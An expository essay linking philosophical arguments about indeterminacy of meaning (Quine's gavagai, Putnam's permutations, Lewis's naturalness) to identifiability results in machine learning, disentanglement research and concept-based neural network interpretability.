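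Suppose the speaker answers "yes" when the ear and the foot are on one rabbit and "no" when they are on two. These answers are right if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and the other expression means "is the same as". They are also right if "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and the other expression means "belongs to the same animal as". Quine held that each scheme could be extended to the whole language and fit everything speakers are disposed to say.

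Quine never produced two complete translation manuals for a real language, which would have meant doing a huge translation job twice. He argued from the kind of evidence that a linguist can have. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist may be wrong.

This conclusion applies mostly to words rather than to simple sentences about what is in view. "There's a rabbit" is a good translation of the whole sentence "Gavagai" because both sentences are linked in the same way to what people see. That translation leaves open which things the word "gavagai" applies to. Similarly, two classifiers can agree on every picture of a rabbit but divide up the pictures differently before producing the label.

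### Swapping what words refer to

Putnam argued that even the truth value of every sentence doesn't determine what the words refer to. For example, suppose a world contains only a cat, a dog and a parrot. The dog chases the cat, and the cat chases the parrot. Now suppose we shift every reference from the cat to the dog, from the dog to the parrot and from the parrot to the cat.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
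|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the parrot |
| "Polly" | the parrot | the cat |
| "has fur" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the parrot |
| "chases" | dog chases cat, cat chases parrot | parrot and dog, dog and cat |

In the ordinary interpretation, "Felix has fur" is true because the cat has fur. In the permuted one, "Felix" refers to the dog, and "has fur" applies to the dog and the parrot, so the sentence is still true. "Polly has fur" is false in both, and "Rex chases Felix" is true in both.

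To see why this always works, let $I(n)$ be the object that a name $n$ refers to, $I(F)$ the set of objects to which a predicate $F$ applies, and $\pi$ the permutation. Since $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same place,

$$I(n) \in I(F) \iff \pi(I(n)) \in \pi(I(F)).$$

The same holds for relations such as "chases". The truth values of longer sentences, with words like "not" and "everything", depend on these simple cases, so they don't change either. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, so six interpretations fit the truth values of all the sentences in this language equally well.

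A real speaker also responds to changes in the world, for example by saying "A cat is on a mat" only when one is. Putnam accounted for this by letting the reference of a word depend on the situation. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the starred words refer to cats and mats. In every other situation they refer to things, such as quarks, that make the sentence false. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the situations where "A cat is on a mat" is true, so a speaker would say the sentence on the same occasions whichever meaning they had in mind.

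The natural answer is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, made up of further sentences in which a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Reason, Truth and History*, the book that contains the cat\* example, he was replying to the philosopher Hartry Field, who had proposed that reference is a specific causal relation.

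Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might really mean "cherry". According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he used this result to try to refute metaphysical realism, which holds that even a theory that fits every possible observation and meets every theoretical standard could be false. Abbott and Hauser contrast him with Quine, who apparently thought that the indeterminacy is real. Anyone who rejects both conclusions has to explain what rules out the permuted interpretations, since the truth of sentences doesn't.

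### Charity

In radical interpretation, a term Donald Davidson introduced in 1973, the interpreter can find out which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But whether someone holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe. A person who calls a hare "gavagai" may have mistaken it for a rabbit, or may use the word for hares as well. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings on that assumption. "Hedgehog" is then a bad translation of "gavagai", since it would make the speaker wrong about nearly every rabbit.

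Charity adds a rule for the interpreter, but no further observation about the speaker or the world. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker without it. The rule excludes translations that make the speaker foolish, but it does not help the interpreter choose among translations that make the speaker equally right. Putnam's strange interpretations change what words refer to but preserve the truth values of sentences, so a speaker has just as many true beliefs under them as under the ordinary interpretation. Similarly, "undetached rabbit part" works as well as "rabbit" as a translation if the interpreter adjusts the other translations to match.

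Lewis favoured a more sophisticated rule, under which the interpreter looks for attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the speaker's life. This allows for mistakes by people who have lived in deceptive conditions. It also counts against grue, because expecting unexamined emeralds to be blue seems unreasonable. But the interpreter must then explain why it is unreasonable, even though the evidence for "green" and "grue" is the same.

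### Facts about the speaker

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 by looking at how words combine. Suppose the linguist has found a word for "white" and asks about a "white gavagai" when the only animal in view is a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", the speaker should agree, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If the speaker agrees only when the whole animal is white, that favours "rabbit".

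A defender of Quine can retranslate "white", in this combination, as "part of a white animal". Evans thought that a theory of meaning should do more than pair up sentences, which is all a translation manual has to do. It should explain how people who know a limited stock of words can understand new combinations of them. If speakers never treat one part of a rabbit differently from another when they use "gavagai", referring to rabbit parts explains nothing about this ability. Evans therefore also requires an interpretation to reflect the structure of what the speaker has learned.

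This is a good objection to the rabbit-parts interpretation, but a weaker one to a permutation. In the three-object world, the permutation reinterprets every name and predicate in the same way, so the words combine exactly as before.

Noam Chomsky made a more general objection in the late 1960s. He argued that every empirical theory goes beyond its evidence, yet physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about physics. On his view, if several translations fit what speakers say, that is ordinary underdetermination, and linguists should look for the best explanation, as other scientists do. Quine answered that translation is different because two conflicting translation manuals could remain possible even after all the facts about nature were fixed. He was willing to grant that a bilingual person has one particular translation scheme in their nervous system, but he argued that a second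 bilingual could have a conflicting scheme and still speak each language just as the first does.

Chomsky's objection adds the assumption that there is a fact in the speaker's mind for the linguist to discover. The objection is convincing for grue, where the rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. For gavagai, it depends on whether facts about the mind favour one translation manual, and Quine denied that they do.

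Research on children supplies some facts of this kind. Quine noticed that linguists prefer to translate short words as names for whole objects. He thought this habit sensible, but warned against mistaking it for a law about speakers. Experiments published in 1991 by Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke suggest that young speakers do have such a preference. Two-year-olds who heard a new word for an unfamiliar solid object applied it to another whole object of the same shape, even in a different material, rather than to pieces of the original material. When the word was for something that wasn't solid, such as a cream, they went by substance instead of shape.

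Results like these make "rabbit" a much better guess than "rabbit part", though a determined sceptic could reinterpret the children's choices too. They also explain why people seldom run into Quine's problem with each other, because a parent and child who share a bias will tend to settle on the same meaning. The evidence for this bias comes from human learners, however, and nobody can assume that a network trained on pixels or text has it.

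### Natural properties

Lewis agreed that behaviour leaves too much open, and he gave his own proof. In his simplified version, an interpretation of a person assigns each way the world might be a probability and a score for how much the person wants it. It fits if it makes the person's actions reasonable given their evidence.

Consider two possible worlds that agree on everything the person will ever see or do. In one of them, the emeralds that the person never sees are green, and in the other they are blue. Suppose that the person gives the green world a 90% chance and values it at 10, and gives the blue world a 10% chance and values it at 0. The expected value is

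$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

If we swap the worlds, so that the person is 90% sure of the blue world and values it at 10, the expected value is still 9, and every choice that was reasonable before is still reasonable. We therefore can't tell the two interpretations apart from behaviour, even though the person's beliefs and desires under one are the opposite of those under the other.

Lewis's remedy is to count the more natural candidate as the right interpretation, all else being equal. Some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that share them are objectively alike. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. Similarly, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas quadding, as Lewis puts it, is "worse by a disjunction". A person can still mean quaddition, for example by deciding to tease philosophers,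 but addition is the default interpretation unless something about the person counts in favour of quaddition.

Naturalness also favours some objects over others. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not where the chunk ends, so Bruce is a much better candidate for a word to refer to. By the same reasoning, a rabbit is a better candidate than an arbitrary undetached part of one.

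In the three-object world, this standard allows "Felix" to refer to the dog, since a dog is as natural an object as a cat. But "has fur" now applies to the dog and the parrot and not to the cat, which is a less natural grouping. Abbott and Hauser note that some indeterminacy remains, because naturalness is a matter of degree.

Putnam could object that a theory of natural properties is just more theory to be interpreted. Lewis answers that the constraint holds because of how the world is, whether or not anyone states it. His answer requires objective facts about which properties are natural, and some philosophers don't want to rely on such facts. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* reworks Lewis's accounts of reference and counterfactuals to avoid perfectly natural properties.

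Lewis's proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts, but he wasn't making a prediction about learners. He denied that people's tendency to think about natural properties is a contingent psychological fact. In his view, naturalness partly determines which interpretation is correct, though evidence of a poor fit can outweigh it. A network that has learned an unnatural concept may provide such evidence, as when a bird classifier doesn't respond to a change in the colour of a bird's breast.

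### From speakers to networks

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies radical interpretation to AI systems. He wants to find out which concepts are active in a system, what it represents as true, and what its goals are. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Chalmers compares three versions of the task by what the interpreter starts with. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour. In a 1974 paper, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. For AI, Chalmers proposes "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

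Inferring meanings from these facts requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two common principles. Under the information principle, a unit represents cats if its activity correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, it represents cats if it drives cat-related processing and behaviour, for example if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves it indeterminate what a unit represents. Many theories therefore combine the two, but Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

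Two systems with the same internal workings might represent different things if their environments differ. Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. The word "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, even if the speakers are alike inside. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can include facts about the environment when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

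Joshi and colleagues cite Quine and Davidson for the claim that behaviour alone identifies only an equivalence class of interpretations. In their example, an unknown speaker who says "cold" might be referring to temperature, expressing discomfort or using a metaphor. They add that what an interpreter can discover depends on the available interactions. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, testing whether a model treats a text's sentiment separately from its topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't.

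The magnet and sentiment-test examples are closer to grue than to gavagai, because a further interaction would settle them. Quine's linguist has already tried every possible interaction and still cannot tell what "gavagai" means. A researcher with a grue-like problem should therefore collect more varied data, but one with a gavagai-like problem needs another kind of evidence or a further assumption.

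Networks offer internal evidence that Quine's speakers did not. Quine declined to look inside a speaker's head, even if he could, because he was interested in public usage, not one person's nerves. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl from complete physical knowledge was not a real-life task. With a network it nearly is. Chalmers notes that researchers can have near-full knowledge of the algorithm and of what the system would do under different conditions. They can also change an activation and run the network again. In the two classifiers with matching scores $3r + c$ and $2u + v$, adding 1 to $r$ raises the first score by 3, while adding 1 to $u$ raises the second by 2.

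This experiment shows which quantities a classifier computes with, resolving an ambiguity that the classifier's outputs could not. Those quantities may still have more than one possible meaning. Lewis's argument about swapped worlds takes as given how a person's internal states affect one another, yet leaves the content of those states open. Calling $r$ "red" requires connecting it to things outside the network, through its causal history, the naturalness of redness or the judgements of people who look at the same pictures.

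Quine's linguist had a fixed vocabulary to translate into, but the people who use a network don't share one. Chalmers allows that some of a system's propositions may have no expression in our language, and that interpreters may need new notation for them. Even a complete account of what a network represents could therefore include things for which a particular person has no concept.

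## Can concepts be recovered from unlabelled data?

Knowing which quantities a network computes with doesn't tell us what they mean, unless something connects them to the world. The data might provide that connection. If a collection of photographs were enough to determine the factors that generated it, such as the size of an object and the brightness of the light, a learner could find those factors without labels. People who already think in terms of size and brightness could then name the learner's features.

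Statisticians studied this question long before anyone trained deep networks, and they answered it with theorems. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data.

### Rotating two factors

Suppose that each photograph shows a circle whose size $s$ and brightness $b$ vary independently, both with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. We measure each from its average, in standard deviations. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

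$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of the original factors is

$$p(s, b) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{s^2 + b^2}{2}\Big).$$

The joint density of $s$ and $b$ depends only on $s^2 + b^2$, the squared distance from the centre. Rotation preserves this distance, so $u^2 + v^2 = s^2 + b^2$, and $u$ and $v$ have the same joint density as $s$ and $b$. They are also independent of each other.

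This gives two accounts of how the photographs were produced. In the first, a size and a brightness are drawn at random, and the camera turns them into a picture. In the second, $u$ and $v$ are drawn at random, and the camera produces a circle of size $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ and brightness $(u - v)/\sqrt{2}$. Any given picture has the same probability under both accounts, so more photographs wouldn't help us tell which is correct. But raising $u$ by 1 makes the circle both larger and brighter, by 0.71 standard deviations each, so neither "size" nor "brightness" is the right name for $u$. The same argument works for any other angle.

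Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting equations and unknowns. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution. With $n$ variables there are about $n^2/2$ covariances, but a linear mixture of $n$ factors has $n^2$ unknown weights, so the covariances give too few equations to determine the weights.

If the mixture is linear and the factors aren't Gaussian, the problem goes away. Suppose that $s$ and $b$ are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The possible pairs fill a square, which becomes a diamond when we turn the axes by 45 degrees. At the tip of the diamond, $u$ has its largest value, 1.41, and $v$ must be 0. So $u$ carries information about $v$, and a learner that looks for independent variables can reject this pair. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle to recover the factors up to their order, sign and scale. Neuroscientists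 use it to separate sources of activity in the brain.

### Curved mixtures

Cameras don't mix size and brightness linearly, and independence is a much weaker clue when the mixture can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the difficulty to a construction that the mathematician Darmois published in 1952. For any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

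For example, let $x_1$ be a person's height and $x_2$ their weight. Then $g$ is the share of people of the same height who weigh less than that person. This weight percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Together, height and the percentile determine the person's weight.

But we could also have started with weight and computed each person's height percentile among people of the same weight. That pair is independent too, as is the pair we get by starting with any smooth combination of height and weight. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are infinitely many solutions unless we restrict the mixing functions, and showed how to construct families of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that finding independent components is then a different task from finding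 the true sources.

Knowing how the true factors are distributed doesn't help either, since we can stretch each false component until its distribution matches.

### The general theorem

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would nonetheless learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors with a joint density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

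$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

In other words, every new variable depends on every original factor. One way to build such a function is to convert each factor to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotate the results, and convert them back to the original distributions. This works even when two uniform factors fill a square, which a rotation alone would turn into a diamond.

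The impossibility follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that a method finds a representation $r(x)$ that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors $z$.
2. A second world, whose factors are $\hat{z} = f(z)$, produces exactly the same distribution of images.
3. Changing one factor in $z$ changes every factor in $\hat{z}$, so $r(x)$ is entangled with respect to $\hat{z}$.
4. The method sees only images, so it would return the same representation in both worlds, and in at least one of them it would be wrong.

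*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this, although some very simple methods do learn correctly from infinite labelled data. The theorem covers all possible worlds, however, and ours may have structure that favours the right answer. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a learner can benefit from such structure only if it has a built-in preference for some solutions over others and the data are structured so that the preferred solutions match the true factors.

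### Did the methods of 2018 have the right preferences?

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to compare six methods based on the variational autoencoder. This type of model encodes each image as a distribution over codes and pulls those codes towards a simple prior distribution. Each method added a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained each method with six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds, and scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. The images were simple, such as small shapes, toy cars and coloured 3D objects, and their true factors were known.

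The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, so a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Some of the models scored well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures had no clear relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When both the data set and the disentanglement measure changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 54.9% of trials, only slightly better than chance. The figure was 80.7% when only the random seed changed, but finding the best settings in the first place required labels.

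Locatello and colleagues recommended that later work state its assumptions and any supervision it uses. They also suggested three promising kinds of extra evidence: interaction with the environment, information about which images belong together, and the order of images in time.

### Evidence that rules out the rotation

In the circles example, $u$ and $v$ fit a single collection of photographs as well as $s$ and $b$ do. Each row of the table adds evidence and an assumption that together rule out $u$ and $v$.

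| Extra evidence | Assumption | Size and brightness | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second batch in which the variance of brightness is 4 instead of 1 | The factors are independent within each batch | Uncorrelated in both batches | Correlation of −0.6 in the second batch |
| Two views of each circle in different light | One feature is the same in both views | Size is the same | Both differ |
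| An experiment that changes only the size | One feature responds | Only size responds | Both respond |
| Pairs of pictures that differ in one unknown factor | As few features as possible change | One changes per pair | Two change per pair |

In the first row, the batch number is an auxiliary variable, something we observe that changes how the factors are distributed. An auxiliary variable could also be a time period, a patient in a medical study or a country in a survey. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the factors have to be independent within every batch, so each batch adds constraints that a false solution must also meet. But not every difference between batches helps. If the variances of size and brightness both rose to 4, $u$ and $v$ would still be uncorrelated, so the second batch would add no new constraint.

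Paired views separate factors that stay the same from factors that change, but they can't separate factors that always stay the same together. If the circles also had a texture that never differed between views, any mixture of size and texture would also pass the test.

Experiments on the factors provide the strongest evidence, as long as we know what each experiment changes. We don't need to know this if we rely on sparse changes, but then we have to assume that only a few factors tend to change at a time.

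### A proof, and a step towards causes

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that shows how an auxiliary variable can defeat even a curved mixture. The data come in segments, numbered $\tau = 0, 1, \dots, T$. Within each segment the hidden components $s_i$ are independent, and up to a constant their log-densities are

$$\log p_\tau(s_i) = b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{\tau,i}\, q_i(s_i).$$

Only the number $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ differs between segments. If a component's variance changes, for example, $q_i(s_i)$ is $s_i^2$.

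1. Let $g$ be the unknown function that maps a picture $x$ back to its components. The log-density of $x$ is the sum of the terms above, with $s_i = g_i(x)$, plus a term $\log|\det Jg(x)|$ for how much $g$ stretches space around $x$. This last term is the hard part, because $g$ could be almost anything.
2. Suppose that a rival model, with functions $\tilde{g}_i$ and $\tilde{q}_i$, gives the same distribution of pictures in every segment. In both models, subtract the log-density in segment 0 from the log-density in segment $\tau$. The stretching term is the same in all segments, so it cancels, as does $b_i$. Ignoring constants, this leaves
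$$\sum_i \alpha_{\tau,i}\, q_i(g_i(x)) = \sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_{\tau,i}\, \tilde{q}_i(\tilde{g}_i(x)),$$
where $\alpha_{\tau,i} = \lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i}$.
3. There is one such equation for every segment after the first. If there are more segments than components, and they differ enough, we can solve for the rival's $\tilde{q}_i$. Each is a linear mixture of the true $q_i$.
4. Linear ICA removes the linear mixture, assuming the components are also independent across the data as a whole.

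Each of the rival's components then depends on just one true component.

So far the factors don't influence each other. Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables that do, along with the causal relations between them. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a method that solves part of this problem by finding which of two measured variables causes the other. Suppose we have the temperature and colour of pieces of steel from several factories with different furnaces and paints. The furnace setting determines the temperature, and the colour depends on both the temperature and any paint. The result above lets us recover these two hidden influences, though we won't know which is the furnace and which is the paint. We then test each measured variable against each influence. Temperature is independent of one of them, the paint, while colour depends on both, so temperature must be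 the cause.

Joshi and colleagues say in *Position* that when variables are observed only through pixels, identifying them typically requires data collected under several interventions on them.

### Recovering only some concepts

Most of these results concern recovering everything that produced the data, but Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim to recover less. They assume that each picture has a hidden representation $z$ in which concepts are linear, so a simple concept such as redness is a vector $a$, and a picture's redness is $a \cdot z$. Pictures with the same redness then lie on the same flat slice of the space. A richer concept, such as "small and dark red", combines several simple concepts.

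The evidence consists of an ordinary collection of pictures and some filtered collections. To collect dark red objects, someone keeps pictures whose redness is close to some value $\beta$, with some error in judging it. If $q$ is the distribution of the error and $p$ describes the ordinary collection, the filtered one has the density

$$p_\beta(z) \propto q(\beta - a \cdot z)\, p(z).$$

A simple case shows why filtering helps. Suppose that the error is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and that we filter once for dark red, $\beta_1$, and once for pale red, $\beta_2$. If we compare how common a picture is in the two collections, $p$ cancels, and so does the unknown function that turns $z$ into pixels:

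$$\log \frac{p_{\beta_1}(x)}{p_{\beta_2}(x)} = \frac{\beta_1 - \beta_2}{\sigma^2}\, (a \cdot z) + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side depends only on the collections, so all representations that fit the collections give the pictures the same redness values, up to a shift and a change of scale.

Rajendran and colleagues prove a general result that needs only $n + 2$ environments for $n$ simple concepts. Earlier theorems usually needed about as many environments as the hidden representation has dimensions, which may be far more. However, the new result guarantees nothing about parts of the representation outside the chosen concepts. They also used their framework to make a language model's answers more truthful, with encouraging preliminary results. That experiment doesn't test whether the model represents truth linearly, because they assumed it did.

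Some guarantees are weaker. In the setting of *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), a learner sees many prediction tasks that depend on the same few hidden directions. The tasks can identify the subspace that these directions span, but they identify the directions themselves only up to rotation. For the circles, we might learn that size and brightness matter and texture doesn't, but not whether the axes are $s$ and $b$ or $u$ and $v$.

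Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many identifiability theorems depend on the same kind of subtraction. In their framework an observed attribute $a$, such as a batch number or an experiment, changes the distribution of the hidden concepts $c$, which produce what we see. They define the attribute potential as

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is a reference attribute. If two models fit the data for every observed attribute, some transformation of the concepts turns one model into the other and preserves all the potentials. The concepts are identifiable if the only transformations that do this are harmless ones, such as reordering and rescaling. The potentials also determine when two models that agree under every observed condition must agree under a new one, such as an experiment nobody has run.

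### Learning by comparison

Rajendran and colleagues assume that concepts are linear. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) drop this assumption in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* and use class labels instead. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". They prove that comparing two classes can separate each class's unique concepts from all of the other class's concepts. The features for "predator" and "sleek body" would then carry no information about shells or the ocean.

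That comparison alone might still leave "predator" and "sleek body" mixed together. We could separate them by adding a class of animals that have sleek bodies but don't hunt. With enough variety, every concept that depends on the class becomes identifiable, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each concept. If there is too little variety for some concepts, the guarantee still holds for the others, which is useful because real data rarely have enough variety for every concept.

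The theorem also requires that concepts be independent of each other within a class, and that the learner use no more links between classes and concepts than there really are. Background concepts such as lighting, which don't depend on the class, need a further condition. The images aren't entirely unlabelled either, since each is already labelled as a shark or a turtle.

### Sentiment and topic

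Sparse shift autoencoders, which Shruti Joshi and others introduced in 2025, apply the idea of sparse changes to language models. Unlike ordinary sparse autoencoders, they work on the difference between the activations for two texts, and assume that only a few concepts changed from one to the other. Nobody has to specify which concepts changed or how many. According to Joshi and colleagues, the concepts that vary in the data are identifiable up to order and scale if the changes are diverse enough.

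They illustrate the limit with sentiment and topic. Suppose that a collection of reviews contains only praise for hotels and complaints about restaurants:

| Review | In the data? | Positive | About a hotel | Positive and about a hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a hotel | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint about a restaurant | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise for a restaurant | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaint about a hotel | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

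The three features agree on every review in the data. Sentiment and topic always vary together, so no method that learns from how these reviews vary can separate them. A method that penalises changes will even favour a blend, since one blended feature can account for a difference that would otherwise require two features.

Researchers could fix this by collecting some complaints about hotels, but they would first have to know that the complaints are missing. This is easy to check with two concepts, but a large collection of text may contain thousands, some of which always change together without anyone noticing.

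### Can we trust the scores?

Researchers usually check such methods on artificial data, where they know the true factors and can score how well the learned features match them. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves. They constructed representations with known flaws instead of training networks, so any misleading result had to come from the score.

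The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different feature, chosen to make the correlations as high as possible, and averages them. It can go wrong in several ways:

- **Noise.** With many features and few samples, some features match the factors by chance. In one test with half as many features as samples, the MCC was 0.83 for a representation that was pure noise.
- **Correlated factors.** Consider the mixed features $2s + b$ and $s + 2b$. If size and brightness are independent, each feature has a correlation of 0.89 with the factor it mostly follows. If size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 0.99, although the features are exactly as mixed as before.
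- **Missing factors.** The MCC scores only the pairs it makes, so a representation that keeps one factor and loses all the others can get a perfect 1.
- **Shared work.** If two features store an angle as its sine and cosine, they determine the angle together, but neither matches it alone. The MCC penalises this even though nothing is lost.

The problem with noise disappears as the number of samples grows, but the others remain. $R^2$, which measures how well a linear combination of the features predicts each factor, was robust to both noise and correlated factors. But it gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixture, so it doesn't distinguish $s$ and $b$ from $u$ and $v$. The disentanglement part of the DCI score also has flaws. Its score for a mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

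No score passed every test, so a high MCC is weak evidence that a method has recovered the factors unless the researchers also report a random representation's score. These scores also require the true factors, so researchers can't compute them for a model trained on real data unless someone annotates that data.

### From factors to understanding

Even if the assumptions hold and the learner has recovered the generative factors, people can understand its features only if they have concepts for those factors and divide them up in the same way.

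According to Joshi and colleagues, work on causal representation learning generally assumes that human-interpretable variables produced the data. If that is true, recovering the variables yields something people can interpret. But the recovery theorems would apply equally to variables that nobody has a concept for, because the proofs don't depend on human concepts.

A representation can keep all the information about a system and still lack a feature for a concept someone needs, even when all the factors are familiar. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider a resistor with temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Resistance depends on temperature, and $V = IR$, so $T$ and $I$ determine the other two. A learner that stores only $T$ and $I$ has lost no information, but an electrician won't find a feature for voltage. A learner that stores all four is equally correct. Which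 description is better depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

Changes that a theorem allows as harmless may still matter to a person. In the proof with segments, the learner recovers $q_i(s_i)$, which may be the square of the component $s_i$. If the component is brightness, this feature is disentangled because it depends only on brightness. But it is not monotonic, since very dark and very bright circles get the same value, so "brightness" would be a misleading name for it.

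Hyvärinen and colleagues say that the components found by deep networks are often very difficult to interpret, and they don't claim that identifiable features will be understandable. They say identifiability may be mainly useful for purposes other than interpretation. For example, a component could help to diagnose a disease even if no doctor could say what it measures.

Zheng and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing premise. They cite decades of psychological research suggesting that people, including young children, learn concepts by comparing classes of things. If people and machines compare the same classes and both learn the true concepts, their concepts will match. But the theorem requires a learner that fits the data perfectly and uses as few links as possible, and nobody has shown that children meet these conditions. Zheng and colleagues present human learning as the inspiration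 for their theory, and their experiments test machines.

A more direct route is to use extra evidence that includes a person's judgements. A batch number or a change of furnace can restore identifiability, but it is evidence about the world, so whether a person shares the resulting concept remains open. If a person filters the pictures for dark red, the resulting collections also carry information about that person. For example, if the person were colour-blind, the method of Rajendran and colleagues would recover the distinction that this person draws, whether or not it matched any single factor in the world. The person would not have to label the model's features.

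## Do correct answers show that a model has the intended concepts?

People more often label pictures with the final answer, such as "stop" for a junction, than filter them by concept, because answer labels are easier to provide. Concept-based models seem well suited to these labels because they compute the answer from their concepts, but correct answers don't guarantee that the concepts are correct.

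In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a task where this conclusion fails. In MNIST-SumParity, a model receives two images of handwritten digits and must output whether their sum is odd. Its first stage, the concept extractor, should turn each image into a digit from 0 to 9. Its second stage, the inference layer, computes the label from the two digits. Suppose the extractor instead outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one.

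| Images | Intended concepts | Their sum | Parity concepts | Their sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 7, 2 | 9 | 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| 7 and 3 | 7, 3 | 10 | 1, 1 | 2 | even |
| 4 and 8 | 4, 8 | 12 | 0, 0 | 0 | even |

Whether a sum is odd depends only on which of the numbers in it are odd, so the labels agree for all 100 combinations of digits. More images wouldn't help distinguish the concepts, just as more photographs couldn't distinguish "red" and "car" from mixtures of the two. But anyone who reads the concepts "1, 0" as the digits 1 and 0 will be wrong about both images in the first row.

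This is a reasoning shortcut, since the unintended concepts still give the correct labels. Bortolotti and colleagues also give the example of a driving network whose inference layer contains the traffic laws. The network may confuse pedestrians with red lights, because a car has to stop for both. The confusion does no harm until someone reuses the concepts under different rules, for example in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights.

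### What counts as the intended concepts

To define success, Bortolotti and colleagues describe a model with two functions. The function $\alpha$ takes the true concepts $g$ to the concepts that the extractor outputs, and $\beta$ takes those to a label. If $\beta^*$ is the correct rule, the model has the intended semantics when

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g) \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\, \psi^{-1}(c)\big).$$

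Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts, and $\psi$ relabels each concept's values one-to-one. The extractor may therefore use its own code, as long as each symbol stands for one value of one true concept and the inference layer decodes the symbols before applying the right rule.

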